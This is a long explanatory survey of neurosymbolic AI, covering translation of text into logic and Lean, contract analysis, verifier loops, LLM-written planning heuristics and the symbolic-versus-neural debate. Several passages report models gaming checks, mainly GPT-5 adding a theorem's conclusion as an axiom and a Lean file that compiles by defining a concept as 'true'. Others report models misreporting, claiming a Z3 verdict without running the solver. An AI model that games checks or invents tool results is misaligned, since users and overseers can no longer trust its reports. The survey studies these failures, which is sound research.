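The models showed little sign of systematic gaming. When they chose freely and gave a definite answer, it was correct 94–98% of the time. When they had to prove a specified answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed 124 wrong answers and judged the formalization faithful in 95 of them. It judged 16% unfaithful without the hint and 35% with it, though the second figure represents only 17 cases.

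If the axioms match the text and the proof is valid, the answer should be right, so each of the 95 "faithful" wrong answers must involve a flawed or ambiguous problem, an answer that doesn't match the proof, or a translation error that the reviewing model missed. There is evidence for the first and last. Eight FOLIO problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, and when the researchers checked 50 of the reviewing model's judgments by hand, they found that it had missed an error in six. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the change in its chain of thought, but the reviewing model missed it.

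In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs took more attempts (an average of 2.06, compared with 1.31), so it probably added axioms after failing to prove the theorem without them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, and its mistakes came earlier, in the translation.

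One problem shows the difference. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule that connects winning at a place with winning at an event held there. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", even though its proof compiled. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, after noting in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which matched the label. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage reveals the one GPT-5 added, but it doesn't reveal what DeepSeek-R1 did, because DeepSeek-R1's output is consistent throughout.

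The 107 cases may reflect the two-stage design more than GPT-5's ability. The second stage could not send a bad formalization back, and it was instructed to produce a complete proof, although about a third of FOLIO's conclusions are neither provable nor refutable. The good single-pass results are also weaker than they seem, because the automatic checks flagged only wrong answers, altered axioms and problems where the model proved both answers. They would miss an unfaithful formalization that led to the right answer. The researchers did review a sample of correct answers, but with the same reviewing model.

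### University mathematics in Lean

In mathematics, models can use Mathlib, Lean's large library of definitions, instead of inventing their own predicates, but a library definition may not match the textbook's. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib gives every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix for those that have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean version of the theorem, which makes that version false. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers is a similar trap because it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026).

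Zhang and colleagues had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, had the most accepted translations. 87.2% of its translations compiled, but only 57.7% were accepted. Human reviewers then read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority of reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong. So almost a quarter of all the agent's translations compiled but had the wrong meaning.

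Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools and only one attempt, and over 94% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own one-attempt translations. A closer review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the others to GPT-5.2's grading. The review isn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 carried out its first stage. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

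These results illustrate a general problem with automatic judges. As a model's translations improve, a smaller share of the judge's rejections are correct. Suppose that a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the model's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but that share falls to 8% if only 1% of the translations are unfaithful.

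### From templates to natural text

Models translate text built from templates far better than text written by people. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translate five sets of logic problems, and estimated translation accuracy from the share of solver answers that were correct.

| Problems | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction | 96% | 90% |
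| ProntoQA (templates) | 91% | 88% |
| ProofWriter (templates) | 83% | 82% |
| FOLIO (written by people) | 74% | 72% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 43% | 40% |

These sets differ in more than the type of text. They use four different solvers, and the AR-LSAT puzzles would be harder to encode even in very plain English. The models are also old. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 answered 85–87% of FOLIO problems correctly when they could choose their answer.

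Small models show a wider gap between ProofWriter and FOLIO. Thatikonda and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to translate problems into logic. Using a solver, the models answered 93–98% of ProofWriter problems correctly but only 30–41% of FOLIO problems. Part of the difference comes from syntax, since the solver could run only 55–70% of the FOLIO translations. The training data also contained far more examples from ProofWriter than from FOLIO.

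Planning problems seem to be harder still. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8–34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. The survey gives most of its main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in a narrow area. A figure from one benchmark is also weak evidence of how well the best current models perform.

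Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, has the same problem. Dantas and colleagues describe translations into both languages as usually valid in form but often wrong in meaning. One of their example safety rules is that a user must authenticate before accessing data. A plausible mistranslation is "every authentication is followed by access to data". A user who reads the data, authenticates, and then reads it again satisfies the mistranslation but breaks the original rule.

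*NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 48 problems into the input language of AlphaGeometry, a program that proves geometry theorems.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | 54 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.5% | 45.8% |

These scores probably overstate faithfulness. A translation counted as correct if AlphaGeometry ran it without an error, and as a logic error if the program went five minutes without new output, so a well-formed translation of a different, provable theorem would pass. A dropped premise can be harmless, however. In one of the benchmark's examples, the translation omits the English problem's condition that side *AB* is shorter than side *AC*. This is harmless because a proof that doesn't use the condition still holds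 when the condition is added.

### Contracts

Contracts are a hard test because their readers fill in things that the text doesn't state. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (*Know Your Limits*, 2026) used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Given a clause and a statement about it, the model had to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers relabelled existing examples by a strict standard, under which a statement is entailed only if it can't be false when the clause is true. They also wrote slightly altered versions of some examples, for a total of 610 examples.

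The researchers compared four methods. In the first, the model answered directly from short guidelines. In the second, it answered directly from a longer prompt that set out the steps of a formal analysis. In the third, it translated the clause and the statement into logic and gave its own verdict, with instructions to run the Z3 solver. In the fourth, it also translated them into logic, but the researchers ran Z3 and used the solver's verdict. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

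| Model | Short guidelines | Longer prompt | Logic, model's verdict | Logic, Z3's verdict | No usable Z3 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

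Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy. The longer prompt lowered accuracy for every model, and writing out the logic gave higher accuracy than the short guidelines for only three of the five. Scores with Z3 are low partly because a program that was missing or still broken after three rounds of repair counted as a wrong answer. Leaving those cases out raises DeepSeek's score with Z3 from 45% to about 59%, and GPT-OSS's from 60% to about 64%, almost the same as its score without the solver. Claude's figures are doubtful because the paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with Z3 adds up to only 12%, less than half the error rate implied by the table.

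More worrying is what the researchers call scope laundering, in which a model attributes a verdict to the solver without running the solver, and the solver's actual verdict is different. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when the broken programs are excluded. A user who sees "entailed, according to Z3" has good reason to trust the verdict more than a model's opinion, even though in these cases the model produced it without Z3.

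The models also invented axioms. One clause required a party to return materials on request, and the question was whether the party could keep some information afterwards. The formalization added permissions and obligations that survived the end of the contract, none of which were in the clause.

### When there is no single faithful translation

It is often unclear which assumptions a text permits. Two trained annotators in the contract study agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. One clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer may well think this rules out using it for purposes not stated in the agreement. By the strict standard, that conclusion is neutral, because the clause doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose. Applying the strict standard changed 109 of the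 original labels, 89 of them to neutral.

Both standards are defensible, since the original labels reflect how people interpret contracts and the new ones reflect what the words guarantee. But a translator has to choose between them, because a logical formula has a fixed meaning. Adding the missing assumption goes beyond the text, while leaving it out may lose something both parties understood.

Even the rule about club members has this problem. Many people who read "only members may vote" on a notice would assume that members may vote. On that reading, the faithful translation is "a person may vote if and only if they are a member", and Ana may vote after all.

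Ambiguous grammar can have the same effect. A problem in the study by Kim and colleagues includes the question, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises establish that the weather was sunny and that Alex didn't get sunburnt. The answer is yes if the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?", but no if it means "did Alex get sunburnt, and was it sunny?" The answer key has no. Software specifications are ambiguous in similar ways. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* describes a task that requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

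Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context. A translator can reproduce the flaw or fix it, and a judge might reject either translation. On one sample of translations, pairs of human reviewers agreed only 76–91% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test may therefore reflect how they interpret unclear statements rather than how well they translate.

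### What each check can catch

No available check catches every kind of error.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | Errors of syntax and type | Valid formulas with the wrong meaning |
| Translating back and formalizing again | Meaning lost in the later translations | A first mistake that the later translations preserve |
| Trying to prove both answers | Contradictory axioms, or axioms changed to fit the answer | Mistakes that make only one answer provable |
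| Independent formalizations | Mistakes that vary between attempts | Mistakes that all the attempts share |
| A language model as judge | Many differences between the text and the formula | Differences it notices but accepts |
| Questions to the user | Missing assumptions that affect the answer | Mistakes that don't prompt a question |

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of compiler feedback separately. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, 45 of them acceptable. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and 127 were acceptable. Feedback nearly tripled the number of acceptable translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test from 9 to 76. Across the versions with feedback, 83% of runs that took one or two steps ended in an acceptable translation, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24. A model can also get a file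 to compile by leaving out the mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a file that compiled even though it defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "true".

Back-translation can test a formalization without a reference answer. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, translate the logic back into English, and formalize the new English version. A solver checked whether the two formalizations were equivalent. Before any repairs, they were equivalent for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model identified the first faulty step and repaired it. With Claude Opus 4.6, this raised agreement on the traffic rules from 45% to 85%.

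This method's weakness is that the solver never compares anything with the original text. If the first translation wrongly turns the club's rule into "every member may vote", an accurate back-translation repeats that sentence, an accurate second formalization gives the same formula, and the check passes. The first mistake shows up only if a later step also goes wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses errors that affect both formalizations in the same way.

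It also rejects some faithful formalizations. An annotator who didn't know the solver's verdicts judged that 13 of the 14 formalizations that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had at most minor faults. The sample is small, but it suggests that disagreement often comes from the later translations. Claude attributed over half of the disagreements to the last step, and repairing that step makes the two versions agree without changing the original formalization. The rise from 45% to 85% therefore doesn't measure how much the formalizations improved. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *KELPS*, likewise found that back-translation loses meaning and adds errors.

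Trying to prove both a statement and its opposite is a good test for contradictions, because a solver can't prove both from consistent axioms. In the study by Kim and colleagues, this test revealed FOLIO problems with contradictory premises. It would not catch the reversed voting rule, because the solver can then prove that Ana may vote but can't prove the opposite.

Translating the same statement several times independently can expose unstable choices. Kim and colleagues found that one model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "some" in one run and "every" in another. To compare two versions automatically, a solver must try to prove that each implies the other, which requires a shared vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues had to prepare one with almost 200 predicates. Mathlib provides a shared vocabulary for mathematics, but the proofs can be hard to find.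 Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent. The other 70 may be equivalent too, since the search for a proof was limited. Translations that agree may still both be wrong, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

A language model can compare a formalization directly with the text. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models caught most known errors in Lean problem collections but also raised many false alarms, and that they were worst at judging whether a formula preserved the mathematical intent. The structured checklist in *Fyan* (2026) caught mistakes in scope and quantifiers that a single overall judgment had missed, but it still missed 46 unfaithful statements. In all 46, the judge had recorded a difference from the text as an acceptable conversion.

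The user is often the only person who knows what the text was supposed to mean. Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the club, the question would be whether every member has a vote. This is a sensible use of an expert's time, but the researchers haven't tested it, and it only works when the solver's verdict is neutral. The reversed rule produces a definite answer, so nobody would be asked about it. To catch that mistake, the user has to see the formula in plain English ("every member may vote") next to the original rule.

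## Systems that combine a language model with a symbolic component

A wrong translation does the most damage in a system that solves whatever formula the model writes. Other neurosymbolic systems use the model differently, for example to propose answers that a program then checks, or to write part of a search program in advance. How a system uses the model determines which of the model's mistakes can reach the user and which only waste time.

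| Design | Job of the model or network | Job of the symbolic component | Guarantee | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and solve | Restates the problem formally | Computes the answer | The answer follows from the formal version | The translation and the solver |
| Propose and check | Proposes and revises answers | Rejects faulty answers | Accepted answers meet the formal requirements | The requirements and the checker |
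| Guide a planner | Writes a program that estimates progress | Searches for a plan | The plan works, and with an added proof, none is cheaper | The description of the actions and the search program |
| Guide a proof | Suggests steps | Applies and checks each step | The theorem follows from the axioms | The formal statement and the checker |
| Search for programs | Little or nothing | Builds and tests programs | The program reproduces the examples | The examples, which must single out one rule |

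### The model translates and a solver answers

In the simplest design, the model turns a question into a program or a set of formulas, a tool computes the answer, and the model puts the result back into words. PAL, a 2022 system, used Python. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* compares the approach to a person consulting a calculator. If asked how many rolls are left after a baker makes 24 and sells three bags of five, the model writes 24 − 3 × 5 and the interpreter returns 9.

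Three systems from 2023 use a language model to translate problems into logic for a solver. In SatLM, the model writes constraints and the solver solves them. Logic-LM returns the solver's error messages to the model, which then repairs its formulas. LINC translates each problem several times and takes the solver's most common answer. Error messages expose malformed formulas and voting removes occasional mistakes, but neither corrects a misreading that the model makes every time.

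The design works well when the formal version is easy to get right. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a 2026 robotics experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi. A system that combined a neural network for recognising patterns with a symbolic planner solved the three-block puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. The hybrid also solved a four-block version it had not seen before 78% of the time, while the neural models never solved it. A planner can solve either puzzle every time, so the hybrid's remaining failures probably came from perception or movement. Marcus concedes that the designers built the hybrid for this purpose, which makes the result weak evidence about general-purpose systems.

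Combining a language model with a solver works less well on ordinary text. On real contract clauses, four of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested were less accurate with the solver's verdict than when they answered directly.

### The model proposes and a checker rejects

Kambhampati and colleagues set out a general version of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model proposes a plan, and a set of programs called critics tests it. Each critic checks certain requirements, and any problems it finds go into the next prompt. For a trip, one critic might add up the prices while another checks that no flight leaves before the previous one lands. The model can also help a user fill in a vague request or convert a plan into a format the critics can read, but it never verifies its own output.

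According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), the system's soundness comes from its critics, and its completeness depends on whether the model can generate every relevant candidate. The critics must also cover every requirement, because a plan can pass every critic and still break a rule that none of them checks.

Software verification suits this design because the requirements are already formal. To prove something about a program with a loop, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. The invariant must also be strong enough to imply the desired property when the loop ends. Invariants can be difficult to find but are mostly routine to check. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, in which a language model proposes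 invariants for C programs and the verifier Frama-C checks them.

In one example, a counter *j* runs from 1 to *m*, and each pass either adds 1 to *a* or subtracts 1 from it. Since *a* starts at 0, it must end between −*m* and *m*. GPT-4o proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1. This is true, and it gives the right limits after the last pass, when *j* is *m* + 1. But GPT-4o set no upper limit on *j*, so Frama-C could establish only that *j* was greater than *m* at the end, which is not enough to prove the limits on *a*.

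Telling the model that its invariant was too weak didn't help. The model's next proposal, −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*, fails because a pass that starts with *a* = *m* could end with *a* = *m* + 1. LORIS therefore has the model write a proof of the condition that failed. A separate session of the same model translates each step into a logical implication, and the SMT solver Z3 tests it. Z3 rejected the step "if *j* > *m*, then *j* = *m* + 1", since *j* could also be *m* + 5. After LORIS pointed out the faulty step, the model added the missing limit and the verification succeeded.

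Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 programs. With GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 93.1% of runs, compared with about 85% for two earlier systems that used the same model and gave it counterexamples as feedback. LORIS also solved 47 of 50 further programs with non-linear properties. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, LORIS had no advantage. It succeeded in 81.9% of runs, while the better of the earlier systems succeeded in 82.6% and took a fifth of the time. Perhaps a weaker model can't write or translate a proof well enough for the feedback to be useful.

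LORIS contains a translation step of the kind that audits have found unreliable. But a mistake in that step can only produce bad advice, because Frama-C still checks each invariant against the original program. This guarantee depends on Frama-C being sound and on the programmer having stated the right property, and it doesn't cover whether the loop ends.

### Repeated attempts with good and bad checkers

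Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each independent attempt, and a sound checker tests every answer. The chance of a correct answer within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 99% chance of success within 44 attempts. If every attempt fails, the system returns nothing, so the user never receives a wrong answer.

Now suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and that the system stops at the first answer that passes. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

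*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

With *q* at 10% and *f* at 5%, the share is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. Extra attempts don't change it. They only reduce how often the system returns nothing, and almost a third of the answers they add are wrong.

| Attempts allowed | Sound checker: correct | Sound checker: no answer | 5% false acceptance: correct | 5% false acceptance: wrong | 5% false acceptance: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
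| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |

An imperfect checker becomes less trustworthy as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, only 17% of accepted answers are correct. If the problem has no solution, the checker has a 64% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 20 attempts, while a sound checker would never accept one.

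Adding a second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of correct answers from 69% to about 98% if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. Language models acting as judges often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Feedback can also make errors more likely, because a model that keeps revising its answer to satisfy a flawed checker may exploit the flaw. Wrongly rejecting good answers is much less dangerous, since a checker whose only fault is rejecting half of them roughly doubles the number of attempts needed but lets no errors through.

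In practice, repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent, and even a perfect checker does not help if the model never proposes the right answer. LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of its runs, but 15 of the 460 programs went unsolved in all five runs. Those 15 programs account for 75 of the roughly 159 failed runs. If every run had the same independent 93.1% chance of success, five runs would solve practically all 460 programs.

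### The model writes a guide for a planner

A system that checks one proposal after another must call the model for each attempt. Having the model write one program for a whole family of problems takes fewer calls. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) did this for eight domains from the 2023 planning competition in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. Their models wrote heuristics, functions that estimate how many actions remain before the goal, and the planner used the estimates to explore the most promising states first.

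The prompt included the domain's rules, its smallest and largest training tasks, and example heuristics for two other domains. Each model wrote 25 Python functions per domain. The researchers tested all 25 on the training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and used it on every new task without calling the model again.

DeepSeek-R1's heuristic function for Blocksworld estimates the remaining work by adding 1 for each misplaced block, plus 2 for every block on top of it. This estimate can be too high, but the resulting plans are still valid because the search builds them only from legal actions. A poor heuristic makes the search slower or the plan longer than necessary. Functions that crashed on every training task did little harm because the selection step left them out. They made up 8.5% of R1's functions and 64.5% of those written by a small model trained to imitate R1.

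On 720 test tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks, the planner solved 373 with R1's heuristics and 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic. A much faster planner, written in C++, solved 324 with the best of six general-purpose heuristics. R1's heuristics did especially well in Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport, but they solved only four tasks in Floortile, compared with ten for the standard heuristic in the same planner. R1's 200 heuristic functions cost about $6 in total. In the earlier comparison with classical planners, R1 wrote the plans itself and solved 44% of a different set of tasks from the same eight domains, compared with 52% here. That approach also required another call to the model for each new task.

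*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee that the plan has the lowest possible cost. Its planner uses A\*, a search method that returns a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the heuristic in Lean along with a proof that it meets this condition, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

The heuristic for the elevator domain, Miconic, is 2*W* + *R* + *F*. *W* is the number of passengers still waiting, *R* is the number on board, and *F* is the number of other floors the elevator has yet to visit. A waiting passenger has to board and leave, which takes two actions, while a passenger on board only has to leave. Each floor takes at least one move. Suppose the elevator is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, and another wants to go from 5 to 3. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 2, or 6. The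 shortest plan takes seven actions because the elevator must visit either floor 3 or floor 5 twice.

In the proof, the model shows that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. So if every action costs 1, a state with an estimate of 6 must be at least six actions from the goal. The proof holds for any number of passengers and floors, while tests could cover only a few cases.

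The design also gives the model little chance to prove the wrong thing. A separate program translates the planning domain into Lean, and the researchers fixed the form of the theorems in advance. A controller then rebuilds the files and rejects unfinished proofs and new axioms. The model may add assumptions about the tasks, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it, but the planner tests them on every new task and rejects the task if any assumption fails. An assumption that is too narrow therefore leaves some tasks unsolved, as happened with three of 1,170 test tasks, but does not produce a wrong answer. The tests also exposed a mistake in the competition's training data, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

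LeanPlan solved 348 of the test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner for finding optimal plans. More than half of the difference came from one domain, Spanner, and Scorpion did better in five of the 13 domains. In the three domains that were new and unpublished, LeanPlan solved 67 tasks and Scorpion 51, so recall of published heuristics can't explain LeanPlan's success there. The researchers ran the process only once per domain, at an average cost of about $17. The guarantee relies on Lean's kernel, Lean's compiler, the parser for the planning files, and the Lean definitions of what those files mean. It doesn't cover unsolvable tasks, and it applies to the formal description of a task, so a plan may still fail in practice if that description is inaccurate.

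A model can also guide a planner during the search. In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) split large tasks into smaller ones and called a model for the parts the planner couldn't finish in time. Having the model predict an intermediate state worked better than having it choose a promising action. The planner still builds every part of the plan from legal actions. However, a badly chosen intermediate state may lead to a dead end, so the system can miss a plan that exists.

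### A network guides a formal proof

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine derives every fact it can from a geometry problem. If the statement to be proved isn't among them, the language model adds something to the diagram and the engine tries again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two that match on all three sides, and the engine can finish the proof. According to Scientific American, DeepMind trained the network on synthetic problems written in a symbolic language, which made the solutions easier to check. The system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems.

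AlphaProof works similarly in Lean. A network suggests the next step, Lean applies it and returns the remaining goals, and a search program selects which partial proof to continue. Reinforcement learning rewards the network for finished proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

In either system, a bad suggestion from the network only wastes time, because the network never verifies a step. An error in the formal statement of the problem matters much more. People translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof, and the tests of models on AlphaGeometry's input language show how often models make mistakes when they do the translating.

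### Symbolic search does most of the work

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that Case and Danger built to see how much a system could do without a neural network. AlexNot attempts the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by searching for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It uses an evolutionary method that varies candidate programs and favours the best. Pattern-matchers based on simple concepts such as movement and counting guide the search.

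Short programs are attractive because a program much shorter than the examples has probably captured a real regularity, whereas one that merely lists the examples is no shorter than they are. But the system can verify only that a program fits the examples. If the examples turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4, doubling and squaring both fit, but for 3 they give 6 and 9 respectively.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of about $0.000035 each. ARC Prize lists the top three competition entries of 2025 at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. The winner, a neural system called NVARC, cost $0.20 per puzzle. The competition scores come from private puzzles, so the comparison with AlexNot is rough. Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so AlexNot probably solves some puzzles that NVARC misses.

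By the end of 2026, both were far behind Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% and uses a language model to write the programs. The language model seems to be a much better source of candidate programs than evolution with hand-made hints, although the systems differ in other ways too. Frieder's system also needs far more computing power. Its competition entry used a model with 176 billion parameters, which had to be heavily compressed to fit on the competition hardware, and had twelve hours on four graphics processors. AlexNot gets through 240 puzzles in under five minutes. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can make AI cheaper and easier to inspect, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

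### When no exact checker exists

Many tasks have no formal rules to check against. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that nobody can feasibly write a sound verifier for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, such as judging whether a speech will move its audience. A simulator or a human expert can sometimes replace the verifier. Otherwise, the model often judges its own proposals, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones. The calculation for an imperfect checker then applies, but the checker's error rate is usually unknown.

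The designs fail in different ways without a checker. A propose-and-check loop still runs, but accepting an answer no longer guarantees that it is correct. A planner or proof search can't start without formal rules for its steps, and a program search can't choose between candidates without examples. Translate-and-solve is the most misleading, because the solver returns a definite answer even if nobody has checked the model's translation into formulas.

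Translating a task into formal language can also work worse than leaving it in ordinary language. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes a developer who wanted a tool to flag contradictions between stored notes. An AI agent spent weeks building a system that turned the notes into logical statements for a solver to compare. It never worked, because there is no exact procedure for telling whether two ordinary sentences express the same proposition. Goedecke recommends having a language model compare the notes instead. The model will make mistakes, but so will a solver that relies on unreliable translations, and the solver's mistakes are harder to notice.

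Sometimes a program can check only part of a task exactly. It can check whether a wedding plan stays within budget and whether the guests fit in the room, but not whether they will get along. The guarantee then covers only the checked requirements, and the couple has to judge the rest.

### The dispute over neurosymbolic AI

Researchers have long argued about whether AI needs an explicit symbolic component. Most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who answered a 2025 survey thought that neural networks alone would not match human intelligence, according to Scientific American. Marcus has argued for 25 years that networks should be combined with symbolic programs. But Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that systems built on human insights keep losing to systems that use more computing power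 to search and learn. He says adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" is probably a mistake. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks the argument is a distraction and uses whatever makes robots better.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus counts any model that calls code as neurosymbolic. A reasoning model with a Python interpreter qualifies, since it combines a trained network with a program that follows exact rules. Almost every current AI agent also qualifies, including those whose developers relied on general training and ordinary tools. Under this definition, the claim that AI needs symbolic components no longer distinguishes the two sides.

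A narrower definition would require people to build the symbolic component for the domain and give it a fixed role, as in AlphaGeometry. A model that decides when to write a program would not qualify. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants a more ambitious system, a "conductor" that integrates the two kinds of AI instead of having them take turns.

Marcus also claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His evidence is leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points. This shows that a lot of conventional code surrounds the model, but not how much that code contributes. Measuring its contribution would require varying the code and the model separately.

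ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test. In the same minimal set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of that improvement must have come from the model. Additional software raised Astra's score further, but it did not add a solver. These results are evidence that scaling and training still matter, and that the software around a model can also improve its score considerably.

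Astra's behaviour gives both sides some support. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls its use of symbolic models of the games "*extraordinarily* vindicating", and explicit symbols do seem to have helped. But Astra invented its own notation, which is closer to what Sutton's argument would predict than to a design in which people supply the symbolic part. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people to learn a game, but Astra needed fewer. Marcus thinks the key open question is how robust this ability is, and he expects models to do best in domains where their answers can be verified. The contrast between their mathematics scores and their attempts at open-ended research fits that expectation.

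Marcus's view that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms has held up in part. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always solved the deepest circuit problems when it used code, but almost always failed them unaided. A planner also uses far less hardware and can guarantee its results. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many planning tasks as the best classical planner without tools, which would have been hard to predict from the early failures on Blocksworld.

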